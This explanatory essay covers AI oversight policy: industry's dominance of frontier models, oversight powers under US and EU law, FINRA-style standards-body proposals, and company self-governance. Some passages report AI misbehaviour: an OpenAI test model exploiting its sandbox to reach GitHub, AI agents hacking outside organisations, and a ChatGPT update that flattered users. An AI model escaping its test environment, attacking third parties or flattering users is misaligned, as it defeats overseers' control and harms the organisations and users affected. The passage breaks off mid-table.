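# Universities, Companies and the Oversight of AGI-Level AI

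## How frontier AI moved from universities to companies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across roughly all cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies define it differently, and there is no agreed test for it. Several companies say they are a few years from building it. An AGI-level system is one that matches people this broadly, or nearly does, whether or not anyone has formally declared it AGI. Scientists, companies and governments disagree about who should oversee such systems.

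Universities laid much of the groundwork for modern AI and for decades built its leading systems. Companies now build nearly all frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A company that trains such models is called a developer. Because capability is hard to rank, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten in training compute when it was released. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, often counted in arithmetic operations. Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, since a better method can produce a more capable model with less compute.

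### The change of lead

Universities released most of the significant machine-learning models until 2014, according to the *2023 AI Index Report* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In 2022, companies released 32 such models and universities released three.

Industry's share also rose on other measures. According to *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, a policy paper from the US think tank Brookings, industry accounted for 11% of the biggest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The paper also covers 20 benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. Companies, alone or with university partners, had the leading model on these benchmarks 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time by 2022.

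The Brookings researchers attribute this shift to companies' large lead in data, skilled people and computing power, all of which modern AI needs in bulk. Companies outspend universities on machines and hire most of the new PhDs. All three inputs depend on money. Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, about as much as the US government allocated to non-defence AI research in 2021. The gap is even wider nationally. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

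The Brookings researchers think it unlikely that universities will keep doing the basic science while companies turn it into products, because in AI the two kinds of work overlap. Their example is the Transformer, the design beneath ChatGPT and its rivals. Google scientists invented it in 2017 as basic research, and companies built it into their models almost at once. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still traces the intellectual foundations of generative AI to universities. It also warns that corporate safety research concentrates on work done before release, such as testing a model and aligning it with its makers' intentions. Problems that appear in use, such as bias, get less attention, so by this account the companies that build AI systems also influence which of the systems' dangers are studied.

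Using Epoch AI's data, the *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for 2025, the most recent full year counted. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%), academia one, industry and academia together five, and other kinds of organisation two. Three companies released 42 of the 95 models, with 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba.

### What "notable" means, and what the count misses

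Epoch AI's staff pick the notable models by hand. As Epoch AI explains in its documentation, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark;
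- historical significance of an equivalent level;
- in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff, notability at least as great as the other conditions imply.

Companies can meet some of these criteria much more easily than universities can. The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $500 million, a new one must cost $5 million to qualify by cost alone. Few university groups can spend that much on one training run, and few run a service with a million users. Any model can qualify through citations, but these take years to accumulate. A university model can therefore realistically qualify in its first year only by outperforming every existing system at some task.

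The citation condition also makes recent years look worse for universities than they may look later. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted no notable academic models for 2024, but cautioned in a footnote that this did not prove universities had made none, since academic papers that introduce important designs can take years to win recognition. That edition used a March 2025 snapshot and counted 61 notable models for 2024 in total. The next edition used a February 2026 snapshot, and its chart of models by type of access included 98 for the same year. Because a year's count can grow by more than half in eleven months, small differences between one year and the next are unreliable, and the count of one academic model for 2025 may also rise.

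Sector labels also hide some university work. Epoch AI sorts models by where their authors are employed, and Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from each side. A model by nine company scientists and three academics would presumably be counted as industry's, because only 25% of its authors are academics. Stanford HAI's tally by organisation hints at how much this matters. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois to three, but the count by sector lists only one model under academia.

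Universities publish far more AI research than companies do, which a count of models doesn't show. Stanford HAI found that universities wrote 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' affiliations are known, while industry wrote 11.5%. Universities also lead in papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 such papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies. These counts don't measure quality, however, and Google and Microsoft each published more of these papers than any university did.

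Despite its flaws, the count supports the conclusion that universities have lost their position as builders of frontier models. It would have to have missed dozens of academic models to change the picture for 2025, and evidence on model size and benchmark leadership, gathered in a different way, supports the same conclusion. The count does not show whether people who no longer build frontier models can still understand them well enough to judge them, which matters more for oversight than who trained the models.

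### Whose advice Congress hears

A similar shift has taken place in congressional testimony. Stanford HAI counted five witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the 115th Congress (2017 and 2018) to 37% in the 119th, which opened in January 2025. Academia's share rose from 26% in the 115th Congress to 35% in the 116th, but had fallen to 25% by the 118th and 15% by the 119th.

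| Share of witnesses at AI hearings | 115th Congress (2017–18) | 119th Congress (2025 only) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Other, including civil society and nonprofits | 26% | 38% |

Academics' share of witnesses has fallen, but their number has grown. Fifteen per cent of 102 witnesses is about 15 people, three times the total number of witnesses in 2017. The share of government witnesses fell far more. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but the mixed "other" category is slightly larger. The figures show whom committees chose to invite, which is some evidence of whom they regard as expert, but not of whose advice the members took.

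### Five powers, and who holds them

People who argue about "oversight" of AI often mean different things by it. The word covers five powers over a system, and someone can hold one without the others.

To *set standards* is to decide what a developer must do, such as which dangers it must check for before release. To *inspect* is to examine material the developer holds, such as documents, code and training records. To *test* is to run the model and measure what it does. To *publish* is to make the findings of inspections or tests public. To *stop* is to halt a training run or keep a model off the market. An outside evaluator, a person or body that tests a developer's models but is not on its staff, may test a model thoroughly at the developer's invitation and still have no right to publish the results, let alone delay the release.

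The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Developers, for their own models; some states add duties | EU lawmakers, through the AI Act; a voluntary code fills in detail |
| Inspect | No general federal power; California requires safety disclosures and incident reports | The AI Office, which can demand documents and information |
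| Test | Developers; the Commerce Department's testing body, by agreement with them | Developers; the AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Publish | Developers, beyond what state law obliges them to disclose | Developers, beyond what the AI Act obliges them to disclose |
| Stop | Developers; no general federal power to block a model | Developers; the Commission can call for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall |

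The developer appears almost everywhere in the American column. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the federal government a modest power to inspect advanced models through reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked it in early 2025. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on developers' cooperation. States have legislated instead, passing 150 AI-related bills in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count. In September of that year, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It is uncertain how long such laws will stand, because in December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

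The European Union has gone much further on paper. Its AI Act placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office on August 2, 2026. In the text the Commission publishes, three articles of the Act closely match three of the five powers. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, with access that can extend to source code, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that does not comply with these requests can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). EU lawmakers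 have postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The practical effect of these powers is only starting to become clear. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff days before the powers took effect. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The office has begun with inspection, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and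 Anthropic over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. The doubt is understandable, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model are actions on a product, and Article 93 does not mention halting a training run.

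Geography also limits the EU's powers. American organisations produced 50 of the notable models of 2025, Chinese organisations 30 and European organisations two. The EU therefore mostly regulates models that companies build elsewhere and want to sell in Europe, and its leverage is access to that market.

Universities do not appear in the table. Academics can test models that are already on sale and publish the results, but they need the developer's consent or an appointment from the authorities to see inside a developer or examine a model before release. The five main positions on who should oversee AGI-level systems differ on whether and how this should change. Supporters of joint oversight want university and company scientists to share one or more of the five powers, so that people with no stake in a release work beside those who know the system best. Others would leave the powers with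 the companies, acting individually or through a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its members. Advocates of a public regulator want a government agency to hold the powers by law, so that no developer can refuse to cooperate. A more radical group wants an international project to take charge of AGI, or wants nobody to build it yet. Finally, some argue that universities serve the public best by studying and criticising the companies' systems without taking part in their decisions.

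## The case for universities and companies overseeing AI together

Supporters of joint oversight begin with what each side has. Companies have the systems, and universities have scientists who can study those systems without a stake in selling them. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Companies hold the models, the compute and the records of how people use AI.
2. Universities cover more disciplines, among them neuroscience, cognitive science, social science and law. Their scientists habitually publish what they find and are free to report unwelcome results.
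3. Neither side can judge an AGI-level system properly without what the other has.
4. University and company scientists should therefore share the powers of oversight.

Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about what AGI developers should do for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). Ninety-eight per cent agreed, somewhat or strongly, that developers should have third parties audit their models. But the questions were about good practice, and someone who thinks a company should invite auditors in may not think the auditors should have the power to stop the company.

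### How well the premises hold

The first premise is largely true. Companies build nearly all frontier models and have far more equipment than universities. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a Stanford HAI brief (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024), reports that in the same week of 2024, Princeton announced it was buying 300 Nvidia H100 chips, then the best available for AI, and Meta announced it was buying 350,000. Academics with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight. The main exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. University groups can study these models closely, but the download does not include the training data or records of how people used the model.

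The second premise rests mostly on independence. Its point about disciplines is weaker than it looks, because companies can hire neuroscientists and lawyers too. Klyman and colleagues themselves present Google DeepMind as an example for universities, since it brought experts in machine learning, chemistry, ethics and other fields into single teams. But the people a company hires cannot judge it as outsiders.

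Klyman and colleagues think academia, given adequate resources, could be "a more neutral arbiter" in policy debates, without many of industry's conflicts of interest. They have an interest of their own, since most of them worked at Stanford HAI and they call in the brief for more public money for university research. Academics are also not fully independent of companies. Some depend on company grants, though the evidence on whether such funding biases research is disputed. Others may hope for a company job. According to the brief, the average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta earned $335,000.

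Whether outside researchers can publish also depends on what their contracts allow. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outsiders get access to frontier systems at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published their analysis in July 2026. Nguyen was previously chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

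An incident at OpenAI bears on the third premise. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing on long tasks. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, one of which named the website GitHub. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sealed test environment to reach the site. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of risk. No academic could have found the risk without access to the model, and the public learned of the incident because OpenAI chose to report it.

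The incident supports the claim that outsiders need insiders more than it supports the reverse, since OpenAI's own staff found the problem and paused the model's deployment. The better argument that companies need outsiders concerns trust and method. People who doubt a company are unlikely to be persuaded by its assurances about its own product. Nguyen and colleagues add that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most score near the top, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate issued one day may not fit a system that changes the next. University scientists in several fields have long worked on measurement.

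Even if all three premises hold, they support shared testing better than shared decisions. Two groups that know different things have a reason to pool their knowledge, but they could do that by both advising a regulator. The case for sharing the power to stop a model needs a further premise, that a company with a financial stake in a release should not be its only judge and that independent scientists should be among the others. Klyman and colleagues want public investment, larger interdisciplinary research teams, and new government-backed academic institutions with access to companies' compute and data, but they do not go as far as shared power to stop a model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, comes closer. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he argues that government and big technology companies must not make these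 decisions by themselves, and welcomes a role for independent technical experts.

### What each form of collaboration shares

University and company scientists already work together in many ways, but few of these arrangements amount to oversight. The table sorts the main arrangements by the powers that universities and companies usually share under them, though individual contracts vary.

| Form | How it works | Powers it usually shares |
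|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Both sides design a study and write it up | Test and publish, on questions both sides accept |
| Grants | A company pays a university group to study a topic | None over the company's own systems, unless access comes with the money |
| Secondments | A university scientist works inside the company for a time | Inspect and test; the company controls publication |
| Access programmes | Approved researchers use a model earlier or more deeply than customers can | Test, and publish within the terms of the agreement |
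| Advisory panels | Outside experts comment on a company's policies and plans | A voice in setting standards, but no vote |
| Seats on a governing board | Outside experts vote in the body that makes the rules | Set standards; also stop, if the board has that power |

In the first five forms, the company can usually end the arrangement or decline to renew it, which gives researchers who want early access to the next model a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a company commit to several years of both funding and access in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models the company uses only internally.

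A board seat can give an outsider a vote that no single company can take away. The vote's influence depends on the share of seats outsiders hold, since one professor on a board of twelve can dissent but can't decide the outcome alone, and on whether the board's staff can examine the models directly. Both points matter in judging the fullest proposal for joint oversight so far.

### Hassabis's standards body

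Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, 2026. The US government was already negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). In June, it had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis told Axios the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

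Hassabis proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The AI body would likewise answer to the federal government and get most of its funding from industry. Hassabis argues that it would need substantial funding to hire first-rate scientists and pay for the compute that large-scale testing requires.

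The essay says the board "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis went further in the interview. Axios reports that he wants independent members to be the majority, with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, sitting beside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Without that majority, the other members could outvote the independent experts, and the board would be industry oversight with advisers rather than joint oversight. Neither version reserves a place for universities. Many Turing Award winners are professors, but they would sit as individuals, and the essay mentions academia only to exempt its less advanced models from review.

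In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model called Heron soon after the body opens and runs it on the body's benchmarks. Heron scores above the threshold (where to set it is contested), so it counts as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The body encourages the developer to publish a model card (a summary of the system's technical details), maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research.

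The developer then voluntarily shares Heron up to 30 days before the planned release. The body's testers, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security, measure how much Heron could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. They also check that Heron watermarks its images and reasons in text that people can read. At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the companies, so Heron's developer might know roughly what they would cover. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them.

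Suppose Heron does badly on a biological test on the twentieth day. In the voluntary phase, the developer can fix the fault, postpone the release, or release the model on the thirtieth day anyway. Publishing the result would be the body's main means of pressure, but Hassabis does not specify whether it would do so. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States, so the same failure would keep Heron off the American market. If Heron passed and users later found a critical vulnerability, the developer would work with the body to repair it.

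As a last step, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis does not say who would call for one, on what evidence, or how the body would detect a company that kept training.

Under this plan, outside scientists would have little time and could review only models that are due for release. The essay sets the review period at "up to 30 days", although Kahn reports it as at least 30 days. A developer that kept Heron for its own use, for example to help build a successor, would not trigger a review. That is a serious gap in a plan for AGI, because Hassabis's own list of coming dangers includes systems that improve themselves. Access to internal models, which Nguyen and colleagues demand, would close this gap.

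The plan also relies more on scientists' independence than on the breadth of their expertise. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Neuroscientists and psychologists seem well placed to test for those capabilities, but the tests in the essay are mostly about security. Hassabis also writes that the economic and philosophical questions raised by AGI should not be left to technologists alone, but he gives the standards body no role in answering them.

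### Google's version

About three weeks earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. It too would be funded by industry and supervised by the federal government, perhaps through the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. Its board would have independent directors and industry representatives. The FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Training compute of 10^26 operations could define such a model until officials or the FARO had a measure based on what models can do.

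The two plans differ most in who examines a model.

| Power | Hassabis's standards body | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | The body writes the benchmarks and tests | Each developer follows its own published framework at first; FARO standards come later |
| Inspect | Little detail beyond sharing the model | Professional audit firms review standard sets of documents every year |
| Test | The body, with federal agencies and the National Laboratories | Developers at first; independent auditors in the longer term |
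| Publish | Developers publish model cards | Developers publish frameworks; audit reports go to the FARO in confidence |
| Stop | None at first; later, a model that fails cannot enter the US market | Developers attest before release that they followed their framework |

Under Google's plan, Heron's developer would write a safety framework, follow it, and, before release, attest to the FARO that it had done so. An audit firm would check the procedure once a year, and the developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report became final. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls these audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' proposals, describes the arrangement as certification rather than a discretionary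 government power to block a release.

This is a much more limited form of joint oversight. Auditors could confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised to run, but in its early years the FARO would leave the scientific question of whether those were the right tests to the developers. It may be reasonable to start with procedure while the science is immature, and Google intends audits to move on to substance once agreed standards exist. But until then, independent scientists would have little role beyond sitting on the board.

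Both plans also focus on dangers to national security. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about any such body, arguing that the public will not trust it if it measures only what companies and security agencies fear and leaves jobs, privacy and inequality unexamined. They want protected funding for work on these effects and reserved seats for public-interest groups and allied governments. Universities' wider range of disciplines would be useful for this work, but neither company plan calls on them.

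### FINRA's record

Hassabis's idea won quick support. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Critics pointed to FINRA's own record.

FINRA brought 1,147 enforcement actions in 2015, 557 in 2018 and 426 in 2023, according to a Bloomberg investigation published by InvestmentNews as *Critics question Finra as watchdog's caseload plunges* (2024). The number fell 63% in eight years, while FINRA's staff and budget grew. In a letter to FINRA's chief executive, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) noted that annual fines fell from $173.8 million in 2016 to $88.4 million in 2023. FINRA issued press releases on only ten of the 426 actions. Most of Warren's figures come from the Bloomberg investigation, so the two sources are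 not independent.

FINRA replied that it had reduced the number of bad firms and brokers, and that it often combined several matters in one action. Fewer cases could mean better behaviour, but the SEC's enforcement numbers held roughly steady over the period, and Gary Carleton, a former senior FINRA lawyer, told Bloomberg that new trading platforms had created more opportunity for abuse. Some brokers had the opposite complaint, that FINRA's examiners hounded small firms over minor violations. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether FINRA became lenient or more selective.

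The treatment of large firms is more worrying for AI. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's head of enforcement from 2011 to 2017, has said some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In one case that fits this description, FINRA fined the brokerage LPL about $6 million, roughly two days of its profit, for allegedly losing track of hundreds of thousands of trades. Formal actions against large firms fell by more than 30% in 2025 while actions against small firms rose, according to a law firm's analysis in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*.

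FINRA oversees about 150 large firms and more than 2,900 small ones, so it can expel a member without much harm to its budget. An AI standards body might have only a handful of members, nearly all very large, and each would pay a substantial part of its costs. If FINRA finds its biggest members hard to discipline, an AI body with so few members would probably find it harder.

Critics also cite the "restricted firm" rule, under which FINRA can make brokerages with a bad history lock away money as a deposit. Every year FINRA counts events such as customer settlements and regulatory penalties per broker at each firm, then compares the results with thresholds for firms of that size. FINRA began labelling restricted firms publicly in June 2023. *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) reported a review by SLCG Economic Consulting that found no firm carried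 the label nine months later. SLCG's own analysis of public records, which Kahn cites, found at least 13 firms that should have had it. SLCG often testifies for investors in lawsuits against brokerages, so its figure should be treated with some caution.

The rule may have worked despite the missing labels. A firm that crosses the thresholds for the first time can cut staff within 30 days to get back under them, and lawyers told Rozen that their clients had worked hard to stay below them. Some of the riskiest brokers presumably lost their jobs as a result, which was part of the rule's purpose.

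The claim that FINRA never applies the rule is now out of date, because FINRA designated two firms as restricted in February 2026. In June a hearing officer upheld one designation, with a deposit of $133,000, in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026). In July another hearing officer sent the second case back for reconsideration, in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026). Spartan faced a deposit of $1,851,000 and had already used its one chance to cut staff in an earlier year.

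An AI body could still face two problems seen in the rule's history. Members will adjust their numbers to suit any published threshold, which is why Hassabis's secret tests matter. Oversight could also be too slow, since more than two and a half years passed between the start of public labelling and these designations, while AI developers release new models every few months.

### The voluntary phase, and who should pay

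Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who leads the AI safety organisation LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews. But he criticised the lack of compulsion, according to Kahn, and called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis's answer is to show that the tests work before requiring them, but he gives neither a date nor a criterion for making that change. If a board that includes companies decides when the tests are "effective and robust", some of its members will gain from every delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would skip the voluntary phase and give a federal agency the power to block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

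Nguyen and colleagues offer some support for a gradual start, since they think early evaluations should be trusted only provisionally. They propose that the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and be open about how uncertain its first findings are. A law could reconcile this with Bengio's demand by setting a date when review becomes compulsory while leaving the tests open to revision.

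Marcus has argued for mandatory testing before release since testifying to the Senate in 2023, and was "genuinely excited" by Hassabis's essay. The support is conditional, because Marcus wants testing to be mandatory, transparent and independent, and the first phase of the plan is voluntary. Transparency also conflicts somewhat with secret tests, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. A testing body could ease the conflict by publishing its methods and results but releasing test questions only after replacing them.

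The most developed answer to the problem of industry money comes from Nguyen and colleagues. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public governors outnumber industry representatives. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public members' own interests can shift over time and move the whole board's priorities. They would instead split the work into three parts:

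- **Safety specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only non-industry money would pay for these.
- **Testing infrastructure**, the shared tools that make different evaluators' results comparable. Companies would pay for this, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluations**, which public-interest institutions would carry out. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the research organisation RAND with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and having them coordinate evaluators in government, nonprofits and universities.

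This plan gives universities a clearer job than Hassabis's does, and it puts the strictest rule where influence would do the most harm. A company that pays for a testing tool can do only limited damage if someone else decides what counts as a pass. But the plan needs neutral funding, and Nguyen and colleagues do not name a source. Public funds are the obvious candidate, but they would make the specifications depend on annual budgets and current politics. Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude university scientists whose laboratories run on company grants, including some of the people who know frontier models best. A looser version, which barred only those with recent funding from a company under review, would keep more of these scientists and require full disclosure of who pays whom.

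None of these bodies existed by the autumn of 2026. The draft executive order behind the federal version had stalled inside the Trump administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a FINRA-style authority of their own without government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

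## The case for companies governing themselves

Developers argue that they should keep the powers of oversight because anyone else would know less and move more slowly, though few argue that they should answer to nobody. A developer's staff watch a model throughout its training, hold the records of how customers use it, and can alter or withdraw it the same day. An outside reviewer has to learn about a finished system from scratch while rivals, some of them abroad, keep working. President Trump made the point about knowledge in September 2026, when he told journalists that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

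Good evidence supports the claim about speed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it finished the release on a Friday, adjusted the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. A regulator would probably not have moved that fast.

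The same episode weakens the claim about knowledge. OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had found the model slightly off before launch, and that it went ahead because other tests and user trials looked good. A more serious case came in 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about its models' security months earlier and that the company ignored those concerns. Developers probably know more about their systems than anyone else, but that knowledge is spread among many employees, and the people who decide on a release may not hear it or may not act on it.

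Companies sometimes act against their commercial interest. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after its own alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But outsiders hear about such decisions only when the company or a leaker tells them, so they cannot know how often a company faced the same choice and released the model.

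### Zuckerberg's alternative to a review before release

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the fullest argument against outside control of releases in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated August 10, 2026. He argues that because people want different and often conflicting things, no single superintelligence, however well designed, could be benevolent to everyone. Safety must therefore come from a balance of power, in which many people and businesses have capable systems that check one another. For example, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases without deserving to, but justice would improve if everyone had one. Zuckerberg therefore considers restricting access dangerous in itself, and thinks the worst outcome would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

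He also argues that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and delaying American releases by a month could give foreign developers the lead. He proposes that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training, and lend it technical staff. Officials could use both to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the model is released to the public.

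Pielemeier and colleagues read this as a rejection of pre-release review itself, but Zuckerberg's position is a little narrower. He objects to a rigid process and timetable for every case, yet he offers the checkpoints for government "use and review" and accepts that taking longer may be safer when American companies are well ahead. Of the five powers, the government would have the power to test a model early, and the developer would keep the power to stop it.

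Early access has an advantage over Hassabis's plan, under which reviewers would see a model up to 30 days before release. But a reassuring result from testing a checkpoint may not hold for the released model, because further training can add abilities and developers usually add safeguards and tools near the end. And if officials did find something alarming, they would have no way to delay the release while they dealt with it.

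The argument about rivals is weaker than it appears. A review that covered every American developer would leave their order unchanged, so they would lose ground only to foreign companies. A 30-day delay would use up half of a two-month lead over those companies, which is a serious loss. But Zuckerberg's own proposal would shorten the delay, because reviewers who had studied checkpoints for weeks would need less time at the end.

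Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power depends on whether defence keeps up with attack. It may in cybersecurity, since the same model that finds a flaw can help repair it. Defence is harder in biology, because a laboratory with a model as good as the attacker's still needs time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there are few precedents for this risk. He would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and speeding up new treatments, and adjust the strategy if harmful examples appeared. Adjusting after harm appears is sensible when harms start small, but it would work poorly if the first example were an epidemic.

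The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). That timing also gave readers a reason for doubt. But Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should alone decide how superintelligence is deployed, and he wants Meta's independent directors to act as a check.

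### Who can overrule whom inside a company

AI companies govern themselves mainly through published safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. In its framework, a company lists dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, describes the tests that would detect them, and states which safeguards it must have in place before it continues. The company also runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

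A framework's value therefore depends on who inside the company can enforce it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed the consent of Delaware's attorney general, whose terms strengthened the committee by letting it require safeguards and even halt a release that the framework would allow. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

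Anthropic put its check one level higher, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, rising over time to a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. They do not vote on releases, so they can influence any one model only indirectly, by choosing directors who will stand up to management. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it also lets investors remove the check on themselves if enough of them agree. The company's planned stock market listing makes the provision more important, because it will change who the stockholders are.

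Meta's arrangement is the newest. Zuckerberg writes that independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He does not say what happens if a release fails. He also acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so the directors who check him owe their seats largely to his votes.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can check the decision | Who chooses the people who check |
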